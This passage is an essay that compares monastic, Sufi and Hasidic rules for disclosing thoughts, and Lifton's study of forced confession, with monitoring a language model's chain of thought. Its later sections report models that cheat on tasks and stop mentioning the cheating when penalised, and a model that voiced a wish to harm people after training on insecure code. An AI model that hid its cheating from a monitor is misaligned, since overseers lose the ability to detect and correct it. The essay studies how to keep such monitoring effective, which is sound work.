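There is less evidence that Najm al-Din Kubra, who founded a Sufi order in Central Asia and died in 1221, required disciples to disclose their thoughts. His *Adab al-suluk ila Hadrat Malik al-Muluk* compares the shaykh to a physician, because the seeker may not know that he is ill or how to cure himself. Climacus wanted an elder for much the same reason. But the treatise contains no rule about telling the shaykh one's thoughts. It does say that a seeker should be like a corpse in the hands of the people washing it, but this describes surrender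 to God, whereas Ignatius used the image for obedience to a superior. A short biography, *The Life and Legacy of Najmuddin Kubra (1145-1221)*, mentions that one of Kubra's teachers was known for interpreting his disciples' dreams and thoughts. Those disciples presumably told him about them, but that is weak evidence of a rule.

The closest match to Cassian comes from Hasidism, a Jewish revival movement that began in eighteenth-century eastern Europe. Sefaria's *Elimelech of Lizhensk* describes Elimelech (1717–1787) as the founder of the movement in Poland and the author of a seventeen-point programme of spiritual improvement. In the thirteenth point of this programme, *Tzettil Katan*, he asks a man to tell his teacher, or even a faithful friend, every evil thought that comes to him in study, in prayer, in bed or during the day, and to hide nothing out of shame. He says that telling the thoughts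 breaks the power of the evil inclination, so that it can't overpower the man so easily next time, and that the friend may also have good advice.

Moses makes the same claim in Cassian, but Elimelech has a man tell his thoughts to a friend. A friend can't assign him work or dismiss him from a community, so this avoids most of the trouble that Rome had to legislate against.

The traditions were not all independent. Christian monks took some of their psychology from the Stoics, and early Muslim ascetics lived near Christian monks in Syria and Iraq, so the monks' and the Sufis' rules may partly come from common sources. Elimelech refers his readers to earlier Jewish books and the customs of the mystic Isaac Luria, and his note shows no sign of borrowing from monks or Sufis. He may well have observed for himself that disclosing thoughts helps. He and Cassian may also have reached the same conclusion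 because both wanted it to be true.

### Confession under compulsion

In *Thought reform and the psychology of totalism*, the psychiatrist Lifton (1961) studied 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese citizens who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communists' programme of forced confession and re-education. They had not entered the programme looking for help.

Two of the Westerners, a doctor named Vincent and a priest named Luca, began by confessing in prison to crimes they had invented. When officials rejected these confessions, both men tried confessing everything, especially whatever might seem most sinful. Vincent knew his first confession was wild, but Luca came to believe his first one.

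Kindness produced confessions too. On Christmas Day guards took another priest to a sunlit room, where a judge offered him tea and cigarettes and sympathised with him about his treatment. The judge then asked him for a confession: "make it really good, so we can be satisfied". Apollos was also kind to the young monk he met on the road, but he did not need the monk to say anything in particular. Gentleness may get people to talk, but it won't make what they say true if the listener has already decided what he wants to hear.

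Lifton found that when people had to confess repeatedly, confession became a performance. Some used it to avoid the thoughts they felt guiltiest about, and gave up small secrets to protect larger ones. The pressure to confess also created new secrets, because people came to resent or doubt the movement and had to hide that too.

Lifton's witnesses had suffered under the practice, so any bias in their accounts probably ran opposite to the monks'. Yet both groups describe people who disclosed a great deal and kept back what mattered, which makes that finding more credible. But Lifton's cases are few and extreme, so they can't show how often this happens when people are less afraid.

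### Where a model differs from a disciple

A disciple usually wanted help. Zeno's visitor kept coming for three years because he hoped to be rid of his passion, and that hope helped Zeno throughout. As far as anyone knows, a model has no such wish. A disciple could usually also leave, though a nineteenth-century nun would have found this much harder than a hermit did. A harsh elder could lose his disciples, which at least showed other people that something was wrong, but models can't leave a bad monitor, so this sign is missing.

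The model also writes its chain of thought primarily to get the task done rather than to report its reasoning, so the text doesn't have to explain anything to a reader.

Training changes the model itself, whereas the old man's rebuke only made the young monk unwilling to speak. The monk still knew what was troubling him and told Apollos that same day. If a developer penalises a model until it stops writing about its cheats, the training has altered the system that produces both the cheating and any later account of it. A kinder monitor may then learn nothing more from the model. The closest equivalent to the monk's meeting with Apollos would be for the developer to return to a copy saved before the penalty.

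A developer can train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one is penalised for what it discloses, and then compare them on the same tasks. This provides a comparison group, which a historian working from the desert stories lacks. The monks' record is therefore most useful as a source of ideas that a developer can test.

### Sorting the lessons

Lessons from the monks are more likely to apply to models if they depend on incentives and information. Both a monk and a model can have information the hearer lacks, and both can do better or worse depending on what they disclose. Lessons that depend on shame, trust or faith may not apply, because models may have none of these.

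| Lesson from the historical record | What it mainly depends on | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Using disclosures against people teaches them to disclose less | Incentives | Yes |
| A disclosure needs checking against conduct | Information | Yes |
| Someone with outside evidence should ask about what is missing | Information | Yes |
| A hearer chosen for leniency hears what suits the chooser | Incentives | Yes, but the developer does the choosing |
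| Reluctance to tell a thought is a sign that it is bad | Shame | Probably not |
| A patient, kind hearer learns more | Trust | Doubtful |
| Telling a thought weakens it | Shame, trust and faith | Probably not |

Take the lesson about using disclosures against people. Hiding something pays when:

cost of telling − benefit of telling > chance of discovery × extra punishment for hiding it

Suppose a nun is hiding a fault. If she told her superior, she would lose a post she values at 5 but gain relief and advice worth 3 to her, a net loss of 2. If she keeps quiet, she has a one in ten chance of being found out, and the extra punishment would be a loss of 10, so her expected loss is 1. She therefore does better to hide the fault. If the superior could not use what she heard, the nun would keep her post and gain 3 by telling, so she would do better to speak.

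This calculation does not require shame. For a model, the penalty for disclosure is a lower training score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common whether or not the model wants anything. Baker and colleagues' model hid its cheating under this kind of pressure, so the lesson applies to models too.

Separating conscience from government could be enough for the nun, because once telling can no longer hurt her, her wish for relief still gives her a reason to speak. A model asked for a separate confession gets no such benefit. If admitting a cheat neither raises nor lowers its score, training gives it no incentive to admit anything. A developer therefore also has to reward honest reports, as OpenAI does with confessions. A chain of thought is a partial exception, since writing out a plan can help the model complete a hard task.

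The claim that telling a thought weakens it applies much less well to AI models, even though Cassian and Elimelech agree on it. The monks who seemed to benefit had dreaded telling their thoughts, were treated kindly when they did, and expected God to heal them. A model may have neither this dread nor this expectation. Writing out a plan to cheat could also make a model more likely to carry it out, because its later text builds on what it has already written.

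A developer can test this prediction by running the delivery-date model until it writes its first sentence mentioning the three dates, then continuing from that point 100 times with the sentence kept and 100 times with it removed. If the model cheats less often when it has mentioned the cheat, Moses was right about this model, though probably for reasons he would not have expected.

### The case that the comparison misleads

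Comparing a chain of thought with a disclosure assumes that somebody is disclosing. It can lead us to imagine a speaker who knows its own mind and chooses how much of it to share, and then to find evidence of that speaker in ordinary sentences. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that terms borrowed from human thinking, including "chain of thought" itself, can bring in hidden assumptions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the name "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a human-like mind in patterns of language, much as people see faces in clouds.

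*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for this objection. It describes experiments with models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search program took to solve it, and the resulting path. The researchers then trained other models on examples in which the steps belonged to a different maze. These models learned to write nonsensical steps, but they found correct paths as often as before, or more often. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps. Nobody could run a comparable experiment on monks, training one on another's thoughts to see whether he developed just as well.

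Kambhampati and colleagues report similar results for Llama and Qwen models that answer questions. Models trained on wrong steps followed by right answers did better than models trained on right steps. The length of the reasoning could also be misleading. A model trained on complicated mazes sometimes wrote until it reached its length limit on a space with no walls, where the path was obvious.

They also tested how such text affects readers. People who could not check an answer themselves trusted it more when they saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it, whether or not the answer was right. So they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Báñez made a similar judgement when he relied on Teresa's plain style as evidence of her good faith.

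Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people should check a model's answers directly and stop looking for meaning in the text that comes before them. They would let developers optimize that text purely for accurate answers, even if it stopped being language.

### The best reply

The maze experiments show that reasoning steps can help a model without being a valid argument for its answer. A monitor only needs text that helps it predict what the model will do, as the reasoning did in Guan and colleagues' tests. So a chain of thought that is worthless as proof that an answer is correct can still give good warning of cheating, and training it purely for accuracy could remove that warning.

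This defends monitoring, but it doesn't show that experience with people is any guide to models. The best argument for that is in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which compares a language model to an author who has learned from an enormous amount of text how to write many characters. Later training selects and refines one of these, a helpful character called the Assistant. Treating the author as a person may be a mistake, but it makes sense to talk about a character's beliefs and aims, and doing so helps predict what the character will do next.

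Their account explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches him to be a bully, and praising him for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches him to act. In their view, training a model to behave in a certain way teaches it what sort of character would behave that way. If so, penalising a model for admitting things could teach it to play a secretive character, as well as making the admissions rarer.

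Two later studies give this view some support. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained a model only on stories about human characters, and the assistant picked up traits from the characters it resembled. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotional content from models' internal activity just as well before the models were trained as assistants as afterward. These findings don't show that a model feels shame, but they do mean that a developer shouldn't assume models contain nothing that works like shame, which is why two verdicts in the table include the word "probably".

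Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. They also say it is unclear whether models treat the chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking or as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's words, and this matters for the comparison. In one of their examples, a Claude model confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then began its answer by saying this was incorrect.

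So the reply works better for what a model says when questioned, including its confessions, than for its chain of thought. A confession is in the Assistant's voice and, like a monk's disclosure, is addressed to someone, while Kambhampati and colleagues' evidence is about the chain of thought. The method in *Story Imprinting* could help settle whether a model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking. Researchers could train a model on stories about people who admit awkward facts, then check whether its reasoning and its confessions both become more candid. If only the confessions did, the model would probably not be treating its chain of thought that way.
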